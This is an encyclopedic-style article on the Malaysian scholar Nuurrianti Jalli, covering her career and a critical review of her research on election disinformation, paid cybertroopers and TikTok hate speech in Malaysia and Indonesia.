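# Nuurrianti Jalli: career and research on disinformation in Southeast Asia

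## Education and academic posts

Nuurrianti Jalli is a Malaysian communication scholar who studies digital media, propaganda and elections in Southeast Asia, mainly in Malaysia and Indonesia. In September 2026, her contributor page on Fulcrum listed her as an Associate Professor at the School of Communication and Media Studies of Sunway University, a private university outside Kuala Lumpur. Fulcrum is the commentary site of ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute (ISEAS), a research institute in Singapore where Jalli was until recently a visiting fellow. She also has a research affiliation with the Data and Democracy Research Hub at Monash University Indonesia.

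In a profile she wrote for the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, Jalli says she focuses particularly on state-linked influence operations, deception with AI-generated material and the accountability of social media platforms. An influence operation is a coordinated, often covert effort by a state or other group to shape public opinion.

### Training and career

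Jalli received her PhD in Mass Communication from Ohio University in 2017, according to an ACPC biographical note. In 2016, while still a doctoral student, she interviewed eight people in Malaysia and the United Kingdom about citizen journalism, meaning news that members of the public produce. Jalli's *Exploring the Influence of Citizen Journalism Content on the Malaysian Political Landscape* (2020) is based on those interviews.

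Jalli's first posts after her doctorate were in 2018, when she held an adjunct position at Curtin University in Australia and became a senior lecturer at Universiti Teknologi MARA, a large public university in Malaysia. She stayed at Universiti Teknologi MARA until 2020, then held a visiting post at Universitas Paramadina, a private university in Jakarta, in 2020–2021. She had already studied Indonesia before that appointment, and her *Fake news and elections in two Southeast Asian nations* (2019) compared Malaysia's 14th general election (GE14), held in May 2018, with Indonesia's 2019 presidential election. She returned to both countries in *Misguided Democracy in Malaysia and Indonesia*, a book with Ika Idris. Free Malaysia Today reported the book's launch in *Authors’ new book exposes role of disinformation in political dialogue* (2024).

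In 2021 Jalli moved to the United States as Assistant Professor of Communication Studies at Northern State University, a regional university in Aberdeen, South Dakota. She also ran the minor in public relations, according to the university's announcement of her first paper for the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington. That paper, "Disinformation and Democracy in Malaysia", is a chapter in *Disinformation* (2022), a collection by Brandt, Ichihara and colleagues that also covers Japan, Taiwan and Thailand. She spoke at a related conference at Brookings that December.

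Jalli joined the School of Media and Strategic Communications at Oklahoma State University in 2023 as Assistant Professor of Professional Practice. Assistant professor is the usual entry rank for an American academic with a doctorate, but "of Professional Practice" generally marks a post outside the tenure track, on a renewable contract, with more weight on teaching and professional experience than on research publications. She continued to publish research, and the university lists her among the researchers of its MESA group, along with colleagues from her school and staff of the Air War College, a school for senior US Air Force officers.

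The ISEAS fellowship began in 2024 and ran alongside the Oklahoma post. It is unclear when she left Oklahoma for Sunway. An earlier version of her contributor page at Fulcrum listed her as an assistant professor at Oklahoma State and a current fellow at ISEAS. The articles on that page run to at least late 2025, so she probably moved after that. Some profiles are outdated. The Economist Foundation, a British charity that teaches schoolchildren about current affairs, still listed the Oklahoma post when it featured her as the expert in a 2026 lesson on lowering the voting age.

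### Writing for policy readers

Jalli was a visiting fellow in the Media, Technology and Society Programme at ISEAS. Visiting fellows join the institute for a fixed term, often while employed elsewhere, and write for its publications. The institute publishes their work mainly in ISEAS Perspective, a series of short papers on current events, and runs shorter commentary in Fulcrum. Contributors to both are expected to say what a government or company should do.

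Her most prominent paper in the series, *Fortifying the Ballot* (Jalli and Jamaluddin, 2024), addressed disinformation and the integrity of Malaysian elections. Her co-author, Khairy Jamaluddin, is a former politician who ran Malaysia's ministries of youth and sports, of science, and of health. They put their recommendations in the summary at the start of the paper, where busy officials could find them quickly.

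She has written for Fulcrum on much more than elections. When the Malaysian government ordered telecom companies to hand over mobile phone metadata (records of calls and connections, not their content), she asked for stronger safeguards and called the exercise surveillance in the guise of statistics. She criticised TikTok's suspension of its live-video feature during protests in Indonesia, partly because small traders depend on it for sales. In a more recent article on online sexual abuse, she argues that governments in the region mostly offer victims relief after someone has found the harmful material, and that they should also stop people from making and circulating it.

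Jalli was already writing about policy two years before she joined ISEAS, when she ended her chapter for Brandt and colleagues with suggestions for Malaysian policymakers. The fellowship gave her a regular outlet and a regional readership, so she wrote fewer interview studies for academic journals and more quick responses to events. Most of her Fulcrum pieces are policy arguments and are unlikely to contain new data.

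Northern State University says Jalli has served as a resource person for the United Nations, the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, and DoubleThink Lab, a Taiwanese organisation that investigates Chinese influence operations. ACPC adds UNESCO and Brookings to the list and also calls her an adviser. Neither gives dates or describes the tasks. A resource person can be anyone from a speaker at a single workshop to a consultant over several months, so the list is better evidence that these organisations wanted to hear from her than that she influenced what they did.

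### Disinformation, misinformation and propaganda

All of this work uses three terms. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, and misinformation is such content spread without that intent. Propaganda is organised communication meant to steer opinion, and it may be true, false or a mixture.

Jalli's definitions of misinformation and disinformation, in her chapter for Brandt and colleagues, also explain why people spread each. She writes that people pass on misinformation because of personal bias, because they do not understand the context, or because they lack the skill to check a claim. Those who produce disinformation want to make money, gain influence at home or abroad, or do harm. The same content can therefore be either, depending on the person spreading it. A paid campaigner who invents a story about a candidate is spreading disinformation, while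 a voter who believes it and forwards it to the family WhatsApp group is spreading misinformation. Researchers who collect posts seldom know what the sender believed, which is presumably one reason Jalli so often writes "mis/disinformation".

Jalli later uses "misinformation" more loosely. In *Reframing misinformation as informational-systemic risk in the age of societal volatility* (2025), she applies it to nearly the whole field, including a fabricated audio clip from Taiwan's 2024 presidential election that her earlier scheme would have put under disinformation. The change suits the essay, where intent matters less than consequences. She borrows the idea of systemic risk from the study of finance and climate, in which a disturbance in one place spreads through a network and causes failures out of proportion to its size. A bank run is the standard example, and she cites the online rumours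 that preceded the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

On this view, a falsehood can do damage even if few people believe it, since it may be enough that a handful of officials or journalists do. Even if nobody important believes it, it can circulate so widely that the truth becomes hard to find out and public bodies spend their time on rebuttals. Responses can also make matters worse. Jalli writes that when Facebook banned the Myanmar military's accounts, the junta retaliated by blocking the platform, and civilians lost their main means of communication while the military kept using it for propaganda. She concludes that teaching people to spot falsehoods is useful but cannot be the main remedy, and that regulators should require platforms to test how false stories would spread through their recommendation systems, much as banks undergo stress tests.

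The essay is a commentary that takes its cases from other people's research. The cases establish that false content was circulating when each crisis broke. It is harder to say how much of the crisis that content caused, and Jalli does not try to measure it. The argument is still useful because it shows how far she had moved from the explanation in her 2022 chapter, which relied heavily on individual readers' lack of media literacy.

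### Why Malaysian elections

Political deception in Malaysia is older than the internet. According to Sunway University's *Digital Media and Disinformation in Malaysia*, governments long used television, radio and the press as mouthpieces, and when digital media arrived in the 1990s, the opposition and civil society were the first to use them to get around state control of traditional outlets. The advantage did not last, and according to Fulcrum's version of *Fortifying the Ballot*, political actors have used the internet since the early 2000s for character assassination and to stir up hostility over ethnicity and religion, which are closely linked in Malaysian politics.

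GE14 made all this a subject for research in its own right. Barisan Nasional, which with its predecessor had governed since independence in 1957, was defending Prime Minister Najib Razak, who was caught up in the corruption scandal around the state investment fund 1MDB. The coalition employed "cybertroopers", the Malaysian name for paid political operatives who post online. Jalli interviewed some of them for her chapter for Brandt and colleagues. They said their job was to improve the image of Najib and his colleagues and to damage that of the opposition coalition, Pakatan Harapan, with inflammatory content about race, religion and the monarchy. One former cybertrooper said Barisan Nasional had to create a perception "so the public will hate Pakatan".

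The best-known episode began when the authorities set the vote for Wednesday, 9 May 2018. Malaysians usually vote at weekends so that people can travel to the towns where they are registered, and critics suspected an attempt to keep turnout down. Volunteers on Twitter began using the hashtag #PulangMengundi ("go home to vote") to match stranded voters with people offering money or a seat in a car. Thousands of automated and partly automated accounts then added the hashtag to messages praising the prime minister or attacking the opposition, so anyone searching for a lift had to dig through them. Much of that traffic was propaganda that contained no false statement, such as the slogan #RespectMYPM, which makes no checkable claim. Jalli attributes the accounts to Barisan Nasional's cybertroopers, though the example she reproduces is labelled only as a suspected bot.

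Barisan Nasional lost for the first time in its history. The interviews and the hashtag campaign are good evidence of an organised effort, but they cannot show that it changed how people voted, and the loss gives some reason to doubt that it did. Jalli's stronger claim, that such campaigns damage people's ability to make informed choices, needs evidence about voters that her chapter does not provide.

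In Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, Muslims and Malays are not the majority. The cybertroopers whom Jalli quotes thought that messages in standard Malay would sound like they came from outsiders, so they wrote in local languages such as Iban. In Sarawak, they relied mainly on Facebook and WhatsApp. Technology companies' analytic tools work poorly in these languages, and WhatsApp's encryption prevents anyone outside a chat from reading its messages, so a false story in Iban may stay up until a user reports it.

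The state's response has drawn as much criticism as the falsehoods. Najib's government passed the Anti-Fake News Act shortly before the 2018 vote. The act defined fake news loosely and applied to people of any nationality, anywhere, if the content concerned Malaysia or a Malaysian citizen. Mahathir Mohamad's government, which replaced Najib's, repealed it in October 2019. In March 2021, Prime Minister Muhyiddin Yassin introduced an emergency ordinance against false news about COVID-19 or the state of emergency itself, while Parliament was suspended and could not vote on it. Offenders faced up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 ringgit (about 20,000 US dollars), or both, and those who financed them faced up to six years. Brookings' *Lessons from Malaysia's anti-fake news act* presents the 2018 law as a case study in how illiberal governments use the fight against disinformation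 to justify limits on speech. The ordinance is also no longer in force, but in *AI, disinformation, and democracy in Malaysia*, Jalli finds similar dynamics under older laws such as the Sedition Act.

In 2019 the Oxford Internet Institute counted Malaysia among 70 countries with organised manipulation of social media, as The Star reported in *Malaysia among countries where disinformation being used to mislead voters, says study* (2019). Unlike most of the others, Malaysia had just seen its governing coalition fall after six decades. It then went through rapid changes of government and held its 15th general election (GE15) in November 2022. A Malaysian scholar who had begun interviewing people about online politics in 2016 therefore had research material readily available.

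## Studies of online politics and propaganda in Malaysia and Indonesia

Jalli first studied the internet as a place where Malaysians could say what newspapers and television would not carry. Within a few years, she was writing mainly about people paid by parties and governments to manipulate what others read online. Some of her earliest interviewees had already noticed the features of social media that later made it useful for propaganda.

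### An outlet for critics

As a doctoral student, Jalli (2016) interviewed eight Malaysians with online followings for *The Effectiveness of Social Media in Assisting Opinion Leaders*. She examined whether social media helped opinion leaders spread political ideas and whether Malaysian law held back critical voices. The Barisan Nasional coalition was then in power and controlled most traditional media. Jalli cites a study of the 2013 election which found that the coalition received 64% of television coverage and the main opposition coalition 26%.

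Jalli chose some interviewees from people she followed and found the others by searching online for active users with an audience and a solid reputation. They included a film director, an opposition member of parliament, several columnists and an official in the youth wing of UMNO, the party that dominated Barisan Nasional. She also interviewed Marina Mahathir, an activist and daughter of the former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad. Jalli spoke to them from Ohio over Skype, FaceTime and Facebook Messenger, then sorted the transcripts into themes.

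The informants liked social media because it was free and easy to use, and because critics of the government had few other outlets. Marina Mahathir said that people who thought differently from the government had no choice but to use it. But several informants thought that campaigning in person still mattered most, especially with older and rural voters. They also complained that insults and rumours spread as fast as good information, and that anonymity made abuse easier.

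Jalli concludes that social media is a tool with no direct power of its own, and that its effect depends on how people use it. This is sensible but rather vague, since it is true of almost any tool. Her informants could describe how they used Facebook but could not know whether it changed anyone's mind.

Rahman Hussain, the UMNO youth official, valued social media because it let him reach more people and aim messages at chosen groups. Fazallah Pit, a journalist, said that some of what was popular on Facebook ended up in the news. A propagandist could exploit that reach and targeting, as well as this path into the news, and Jalli notes that Malaysians of every political persuasion were already using the platforms to push an agenda.

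Her second question was about the law. In 1996 the government had promised not to censor the internet, as part of a project to develop Malaysia's technology industry. The authorities instead charged people for online posts under what Jalli calls "offline" laws, those not designed for social media, such as the Sedition Act 1948. In February 2015, police arrested the cartoonist Zunar over a tweet that criticised the judiciary. Jalli calls such laws "fear agents", and many of her informants wanted the government to reform or repeal them. Most thought Malaysia needed no new law for online speech. The columnist Dina Zaman thought it did, provided the law left people free to air their grievances.

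Jalli infers that these laws can discourage critical opinion leaders and change the tone of what people post. This is plausible, but her informants were all still speaking in public, and she quotes none of them describing a post they had softened or abandoned. To find out how far the law silences people, she would also have needed to interview some who had stopped posting.

In her 2020 article on citizen journalism, Jalli again relied on eight informants. They believed that citizen journalism influenced Malaysian politics and helped shape opinion, but that Malaysians still depended heavily on professional journalists. These views are compatible if much of the audience for citizens' material sees it through established outlets, and some alternative news sites in Malaysia do use it.

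The two articles probably do not share interviews. Jalli conducted the first set from Ohio, apparently in 2015 or earlier, since the article refers to Zunar's arrest as recent. She conducted the second in Malaysia and the United Kingdom in 2016. The same person could still have taken part in both.

Eight interviews are enough to learn how experienced people explain what they do, and they may turn up ideas that nobody would have thought to put in a survey. They cannot show how common a view is, especially if the researcher picked people for being prominent and articulate. Jalli would have needed an audience survey to establish that Malaysians in general rely on professional news. Interviews from 2016 also cannot explain Barisan Nasional's defeat two years later, which she cites as proof that new media can bring about political change.

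### Paid campaigns in two elections

Jalli next worked with Ika Idris, an Indonesian scholar of public policy at Monash University Indonesia. Idris has co-directed the research hub there with which Jalli is affiliated, according to Monash University's *Deepfakes, Trolls, and Cybertroopers*. For their 2019 comparison of false news in GE14 and Indonesia's presidential election, Jalli and Idris used social network analysis, which maps the connections between accounts to help researchers find clusters and the accounts at their centre.

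Jalli and Idris applied the method to six hashtags and also conducted in-depth interviews. The Malaysian hashtags were #PakatanHarapan, #MalaysiaBaru ("new Malaysia") and #IniKalilah (roughly, "this is the time"). Of the Indonesian ones, #DebatPintarJokowi promoted the debate performances of Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, who won the election, and #PrabowoMenangDebat did the same for his rival, Prabowo Subianto. The third was #PropagandaRusia ("Russian propaganda").

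They found that ordinary users shared false news and that parties' "cyber armies" spread it as a strategy. False news influenced political discussion on social media "to a certain degree", and people were more likely to find stories that favoured their own party. Their last finding, that the victims of false content are believed to have low media literacy, is weaker than the others because neither method tests what readers know.

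Idris described the work in more detail in an interview for Jaring.id's *Regulations are not enough to ward off election hoaxes* (2022). She and Jalli had interviewed members of the paid teams in both countries, who said their main strategy was to make people emotional. The Malaysian team had researched which issues were sensitive and listed those sure to provoke a reaction. Some members were volunteers. Others were paid, and the team showed the researchers proof of payments of 10,000 ringgit a month on a one-year contract. Some of the false stories were entirely invented, while others used real statements by candidates that the teams had cut or altered to suit their side.

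According to Idris, the Malaysian network was centrally coordinated and attacked opponents from all directions, often over their identity, while the Indonesian teams mainly amplified their own candidate's message and competed to go viral. The Indonesian teams had many field coordinators, whose posts could still lead back to one or a few accounts.

The choice of hashtags may explain part of this difference. People use a debate hashtag to announce that their candidate has won, so a sample of these posts will contain a lot of boasting. A party's name or slogan attracts a wider range of material, including abuse from its opponents. Idris linked the attacks on identity to the use of a slogan in the Malaysian sample. A stronger comparison would have matched the hashtags, for instance by using the names of the main parties in both countries. Twitter had suspended many of the accounts by the time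 the researchers looked for them, though the researchers could still detect the pattern of distribution.

The interviews with paid operators are the most valuable part of the study, because network data alone seldom shows who is paying. Later work supports the general picture. Inside Indonesia's *The threat of cyber troops* describes a larger study by a team of Indonesian and Dutch institutions that combined the same methods and included interviews with 78 influencers and "buzzers", the Indonesian term for people paid to promote a cause online. In Malaysia, a source told the newspaper Kosmo! Ahad that ordinary cybertroopers now earn about 2,000 ringgit a month and work under state-level chiefs and central coordinators. Batam News Asia's *Paid To Provoke* (2026) reports that pay can reach 10,000 ringgit, so the contract Idris described was probably near the top of the range.

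Jalli also co-wrote a study of online news about ICERD, the United Nations convention against racial discrimination. The government elected in GE14 planned to ratify it, but gave up the plan after some Malays feared that ratification would end affirmative action in their favour. More than 50,000 people gathered on 8 December 2018 to celebrate the decision, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Analysing Malaysia’s Refusal to Ratify the ICERD*. Cybertroopers had exploited similar anxieties about race before the election, but the dispute shows that such anxieties did not depend on them.

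### The book on digital propaganda

In the 160-page book *Misguided Democracy in Malaysia and Indonesia*, Jalli and Idris (2023) moved from false news at elections to propaganda more generally. The American academic publisher Lexington published the first edition, and the Malaysian publisher SIRD reprinted it in 2024. After three chapters on propaganda and its spread through social media in Southeast Asia, Jalli and Idris devote a chapter to each country and then examine the disinformation narratives of both. The Malaysian chapter is about computational propaganda, the use of automated accounts and algorithms to push a message. The Indonesian chapter is about the government's ambition for a "single narrative".

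They argue that state bodies, parties and other propagandists have turned the internet into a weapon, using fabricated articles, doctored images and disinformation campaigns aimed at particular groups. They link these tactics to changes in voting, political debate and relations between social groups, and they see possible consequences for regional stability. They also discuss how governments and technology companies could respond without suppressing legitimate speech. At the launch, Jalli told Free Malaysia Today that she wanted people to know that much of the information they receive comes from someone with an agenda.

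Jalli and Idris made the case about Indonesia in more detail in a 2023 commentary for The Vibes, *Indonesia’s misinformation army ready for war in 2023*, written with Laeeq Khan of Ohio University. They describe a system that relied heavily on civil servants. After his election in 2014, Widodo set up a public relations team to spread the government's account of events. In 2017 his government added Siman, a social media force that any government employee could volunteer for. Its official task was to combat online radicals and help government messages go viral, but the three writers say its real aim was to drown out criticism. It recruited about 5,946 officials through 42 workshops in 2019.

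Siman was less active by 2023, and the communications ministry had come to prefer the government's public relations association, which had members from about 900 state bodies. Public relations officers who publicised Indonesia's G20 presidency on their personal accounts earned credits towards promotion. The government also hired buzzers during the pandemic to answer criticism of its reopening plan.

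Most of this is propaganda, but much of it need not be disinformation. A civil servant who praises the G20 presidency to earn a credit, for example, may write nothing false. The writers' best example of deception is Widodo's response to the 2020 protests against changes to employment law. He blamed the protests on hoaxes, although the protesters had genuine complaints, including that the government had not consulted the public properly. Opinion on social media then shifted towards supporting the changes. The timing suggests a link, but it does not show that Widodo's statement caused the shift or that people offline changed their minds.

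State-linked campaigns have continued under Widodo's successor, Prabowo, and have become more dangerous for their targets. According to Amnesty International's *Military silences dissent with disinformation campaigns branding activists and journalists ‘foreign agents’* (2026), accounts connected to the military have portrayed activists and journalists as "foreign agents", and such slurs have preceded intimidation and violent attacks. Indonesian propagandists do more than amplify their own side, whatever they did under the 2019 debate hashtags.

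Other research also supports the Malaysian half of the argument. Scholars published by Sunway University found that the state had made digital technology part of its disinformation operations, especially around general elections. The book seems not to have been reviewed in an academic journal. In an endorsement that booksellers use to promote it, Jayum Anak Jawan of Universiti Putra Malaysia recommends Jalli and Idris to readers who want to understand how social media affects politics in the two countries.

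### The Pentagon's vaccine campaign

Most of the propagandists in these studies worked for politicians in their own country, and the editors make the same observation about Jalli's chapter on Malaysia in Brookings' *Democracy in Asia* (2022). In June 2024 she wrote about a campaign by a foreign democracy, the United States. Reuters had just revealed that the US military had secretly used social media to turn people against Chinese COVID-19 vaccines. The operation ran from spring 2020 to spring 2021 and covered Central Asia, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to Think Global Health's *US Disinformation Plan Put Geopolitics Above Global Health*.

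The methods resembled those of the cybertroopers. In the Philippines, the US military ran fake accounts that posed as local people and used the hashtag #ChinaAngVirus ("China is the virus"). According to Pearls and Irritations' *US military admits 'missteps' for anti-vax propaganda*, it also appealed to religious beliefs, for example by claiming that China's Sinovac vaccine contained pork gelatin, which Islam forbids.

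In her Fulcrum commentary *The Pentagon's Disinformation War*, Jalli argues that the United States endangered public health to gain an advantage over a rival. American diplomats had warned that the campaign could damage relations with the Philippines, a US ally, but military officers overruled them. She also accuses Washington of hypocrisy, since it regularly condemns China for similar covert meddling. She worries most about the precedent, and asks what would stop a state that may secretly undermine vaccines in a pandemic from doing the same to disaster relief or efforts against climate change.

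Jalli writes that the campaign "likely exacerbated" the Philippines' difficulties with vaccination. She notes that only about 2% of the population had completed their first course in mid-2021, and that most Filipinos reportedly rejected Chinese vaccines and crowded into centres that offered Pfizer's. But the low coverage could also reflect a shortage of doses, and people queuing for Pfizer were willing to be vaccinated. Pearls and Irritations reports that there is no way to gauge how persuasive the campaign was, and mentions the Philippines' earlier, bungled dengue vaccination programme. Jalli's ethical objection does not depend on how persuasive the campaign was, because the military put people at risk whether or not they believed it.

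Responsibility for the operation is much clearer because the US Defense Department acknowledged it. Jalli had no data of her own and relied on Reuters. She told China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, that the similar language and nearly simultaneous timing of the posts shown by Reuters gave the operation away. Those signs alone would have left room for doubt, as they do with the suspected bots of GE14.

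Jalli calls on the United States to account fully for the programme and repair the damage. She also wants Southeast Asian countries to share methods for combating disinformation, strengthen independent media and expose state-sponsored campaigns wherever they come from. Exposing these campaigns would be awkward for several of the region's governments, including those of Malaysia and Indonesia, whose propaganda she has studied most.

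## Hate speech on TikTok in Malaysia's 2022 election

Jalli's earlier research on paid campaigns dealt mainly with Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp. Eight months before GE15, she turned to TikTok in the commentary *TikTok is propagandists’ new tool to win elections in Southeast Asia* (2022).

The 2022 general election was the first in which Malaysians could vote at 18. According to *GE2022 in Perspective* (Lee and Hutchinson, 2026), the lower voting age and automatic registration added six million potential first-time voters, whose preferences were largely unknown. The vote on 19 November produced Malaysia's first hung parliament. A majority required 112 of the 222 seats, but Anwar Ibrahim's coalition, Pakatan Harapan, won 81 and Muhyiddin Yassin's Perikatan Nasional won 74. Anwar became prime minister after five days of negotiations.

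While the parties bargained, TikTok videos warned that the violence of 13 May 1969 could happen again if Pakatan Harapan came to power with its largest member, the Democratic Action Party (DAP), which is multiracial but mostly Chinese. The 1969 violence, between Malays and Chinese in Kuala Lumpur, followed opposition gains in a general election and killed hundreds of people.

### What Jalli counted

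For *Disinformation and hate speech* (2024), Jalli collected 2,789 TikTok videos posted between 1 November and 15 December 2022. Her search terms, which she described in The Conversation (2023), included "GE15", its Malay equivalent "PRU 15", and the names of coalitions, parties and leaders. She also used trending hashtags. She then cleaned the data and kept only videos with more than 1,000 views, which left 679.

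Of those 679 videos, 373 (55%) contained hate speech. Of these, 264 (71%) carried ethnoreligious hate speech against non-Malays, especially Chinese Malaysians. That is 39% of all the videos she analysed.

These proportions cover only popular videos that matched her search terms, and TikTok as a whole could look quite different. Most of what Malaysians watched that month had nothing to do with the election. The cut-off at 1,000 views would have raised the proportion of hateful videos if anger attracts viewers, and so would a search for #13mei, if that was one of her trending hashtags. TikTok may also have removed some of the worst videos before she could collect them, which would have lowered the proportion. The count also gives a video with 1,100 views the same weight as one with a million.

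In The Conversation, Jalli defines hate speech broadly, as expression that discriminates against, insults or demeans people over characteristics such as race, religion or gender, or that provokes violence against them. She does not say there how many people judged the videos or how often they agreed, and she describes the 373 as containing "hateful narratives and propaganda", which is a wider category. One of her examples falsely accused the DAP of sympathy with communism. That accusation has ethnic overtones in Malaysia, where most of the communist insurgents of the 1940s and 1950s were Chinese, but careful coders could disagree about whether it is hate speech or an ordinary political smear.

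Hate speech in Malay mostly targeted non-Malays, while Chinese-language content focused on Malays and Islam. One video told Malay Muslims that their religion forbade them to vote for Pakatan Harapan. Another, with over 16,000 views, showed DAP supporters insulting the clerics of PAS, the Islamic party in Perikatan Nasional. Attacks on Malays and Islam were apparently less common, and presumably fall among the 109 hateful videos outside the main group, along with those about gender and sexuality. However, Jalli may have missed some attacks in Chinese because her search terms for the election were in Malay and English, which people posting in Chinese may not have used.

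The hashtags #13mei, #13mei1969 and #bangsamelayu ("Malay race") emerged while she was collecting data. She writes that Malay ultra-nationalists used them to spread anti-Chinese narratives, and she mentions alleged cybertroopers linked to Perikatan Nasional.

None of this shows how anyone voted. Jalli had no data on who watched the videos or what they did afterwards, and 26 of the 45 days she covered came after polling day.

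### Two other studies of the same election

The Centre for Independent Journalism, a Malaysian free-expression watchdog, ran a much larger project with three universities. The project, reported in *Social Media Monitoring of Malaysia’s 15th General Election* (Hamzah, Naidu and colleagues, 2023), followed selected politicians, parties, news outlets, government agencies and influencers on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok from 20 October to 26 November. Software gathered posts using 544 keywords. Monitors, most of them university students, then rated the severity of each message. Level 1 was disagreement or inoffensive language, level 2 was offensive or discriminatory, level 3 was dehumanising or hostile, and level 4 was incitement or a call for violence.

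Hamzah and colleagues analysed 99,563 messages and rated 18% at level 2 or above. Only 0.15%, about 150 messages, reached level 3 or 4. Jalli's figure was 55%, but the two projects counted different things. Hamzah and colleagues studied largely comments by ordinary users, however few people read them, while Jalli counted videos that already had an audience. Her definition includes insults, so the fair comparison is with the 18%. Limiting "hate speech" to dehumanising language would give a far smaller figure for the messages, and probably for Jalli's videos too.

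The monitoring team also tested how consistently 15 of its monitors rated severity. They scored 0.459 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The team considered this moderate score good enough for such a large and complicated body of material. Still, trained monitors using a written scale often disagreed, which is a reason to treat Jalli's 55% as approximate.

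The two projects largely agree about the content. Hamzah and colleagues found that race was the most common of their five subjects and often overlapped with religion. They also found that the 13 May posts were mostly on TikTok and came from young creators. Some of those creators' videos had a "Paid Partnership" label, so somebody had probably paid for them. The sponsors are unknown, although there were allegations that Perikatan Nasional had hired professionals. The team also looked for bots and cybertroopers and concluded that they did little to shape the debate, and that most of the amplification came from ordinary users' comments. This finding is a challenge to research that concentrates on paid operators, as Jalli's work on GE14 does.

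Hamzah and colleagues report that 13 May videos surged late on polling day and in the days that followed. Mustaffa (2022), in *Rage Clicks, Hatebomb and the New World Order*, describes a wave of hateful content and conspiracy theories about Anwar's appointment after the election. The most notorious videos therefore came too late to change many votes. They could still have frightened people or put pressure on the negotiations, but Kyoto Review of Southeast Asia's *Potentials and Challenges of Social Media as an Instrument for Political Change* notes that the transfer of power was relatively smooth and peaceful despite the racist propaganda.

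In *Platforming Threatoric on TikTok*, Mohamad Jamil (2026) worked on a much smaller scale. She collected 60 videos between 5 and 24 November that played on ethnic and religious fears, and studied how their makers created a sense of danger. "Threatoric" is her blend of "threat" and "rhetoric". She looked closely at wording, images, music and gesture, and found four recurring patterns. Creators set a mood with sound, offered apparent proof such as inserted screenshots, used several voices to make a warning seem legitimate, and extended its reach through replies and translation.

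She chose videos for their fearful content and did not aim for a representative sample, so she cannot say how common such content was. But she can explain how a video with sad music and no explicit threat can still be menacing, which Jalli's totals leave out. She places Jalli among researchers who classify what videos contain and pay too little attention to how TikTok's features shape them, which is a fair description of Jalli's count. However, the count covered only 373 hateful videos, and she cites it as 264 out of "373 GE15-related TikTok videos", which could lead readers to think that 71% of all election videos attacked an ethnic group.

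### The case against the platforms

The trade publication Marketing-Interactive reported that TikTok said it had zero tolerance for hate speech and had quickly removed videos about 13 May that broke its rules. TikTok also told journalists that it was on "high alert" and would "aggressively remove" violations, according to Arab News' *Hate speech emerges on Malaysian TikTok as political uncertainty drags out*. Jalli accepts that TikTok removed thousands of posts and videos after the government summoned ByteDance's representatives, but she objects that this was not enough. Two of the videos she describes, including the one about communism, were still online on 15 March 2023, almost four months after the vote. TikTok's account and hers can both be true, and the number of removals is hard to interpret without knowing how many such videos there were and how many people had already seen them.

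She extended the argument to the whole industry in a paper for ISEAS, *Holding Social Media Companies Accountable for Enabling Hate and Disinformation* (2024). She argues that platforms earn money by holding people's attention and that divisive posts hold it well, so companies have an incentive to let their algorithms promote such posts. She also argues that companies hesitate to enforce their own rules on political advertising because they want the revenue. The point about advertising fits Meta better than TikTok, which had turned off advertising for politicians' and parties' accounts, according to Marketing-Interactive. The "Paid Partnership" labels suggest that sponsors got around this by paying creators.

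Her best evidence comes from tests of how platforms screen advertisements. In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted 20 advertisements containing false election information, half in English and half in Spanish, and TikTok failed to catch 90% of them. Jalli writes that YouTube and Facebook blocked most, although the title of the Global Witness report she cites lists Facebook among the platforms that failed. In June 2024, TikTok approved 16 misleading advertisements aimed at Ireland before the European elections. The tests are persuasive about advertising, but platforms handle ordinary posts separately, and most of the GE15 videos were ordinary posts.

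Content moderation, the work of finding, labelling, limiting or removing posts that break the rules, is harder in local languages. Jalli points to the high cost of good moderation outside the major world languages, and notes that many of the 13 May messages were in local languages and dialects. Moderators also need to understand the context in which words are used. "#13mei" is only a date, and could appear in a history lesson or a threat to riot. Hamzah and colleagues found that *pengkhianat*, the ordinary Malay word for "traitor", repeatedly set off the most severe attacks.

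Language cannot excuse all of TikTok's failures, since the video about communism was in standard Malay, which millions of people speak, and TikTok missed false advertisements in English. Jalli suggests substantial fines for repeated failures and a rule that companies spend a set share of their revenue on moderators who know the local language and culture. She also proposes that independent auditors check moderation and the approval of advertisements, and publish their findings. Lawmakers, in her view, should reconsider platforms' legal protection for users' posts if the platforms' algorithms can be shown to systematically amplify hate and disinformation.

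The audits seem the most useful of these, since outsiders can currently judge moderation only from examples and company statements. Fines are riskier because a company that is fined for every hateful video it misses, but not for deleting legitimate ones, will delete too much.

Jalli also wants the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to develop shared standards, because one country alone has little leverage. She admits that political differences between members make agreement difficult and suggests starting with child protection, online exploitation and violent extremism. That is realistic, but it postpones dealing with the hate speech she found in the 2022 election, because governments have most reason to disagree about hate speech during elections.

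### When governments apply the pressure

A government with the power to make TikTok remove hate speech can also use that power to suppress criticism. Hamzah and colleagues are uneasy about relying on the Malaysian authorities, who they say have tended to be "heavy handed or selective". Officials responded to the 13 May videos partly by warning of action under the Sedition Act, one of the laws Jalli had criticised since her doctoral research.

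She addressed the danger most directly in Fulcrum's *When TikTok Live Went Dead in Indonesia* (2025). In late August 2025, protests spread across Indonesia after a police vehicle killed Affan Kurniawan, a 21-year-old ride-hailing driver. TikTok, which had 107 million users in the country, switched off live video for four days. The company called the decision voluntary, and the communications ministry denied ordering it. But a deputy minister had just announced plans to summon TikTok and Meta over provocative content, according to Tempo's *Indonesian Minister Claims TikTok Voluntarily Shuts Down Live Feature During Mass Protest* (2025). An interviewee in Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026) says the ministry met privately with platforms before the shutdown.

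Jalli calls this "anticipatory compliance". A 2020 regulation requires platforms in Indonesia to remove flagged content within hours or face penalties that can include losing their registration. Companies learn what the government wants and act before it asks, so there is no order for a court to review. Each concession encourages officials to push harder. The shutdown also stopped people from broadcasting what the police were doing, and left more room for rumours that nobody could check against live footage.

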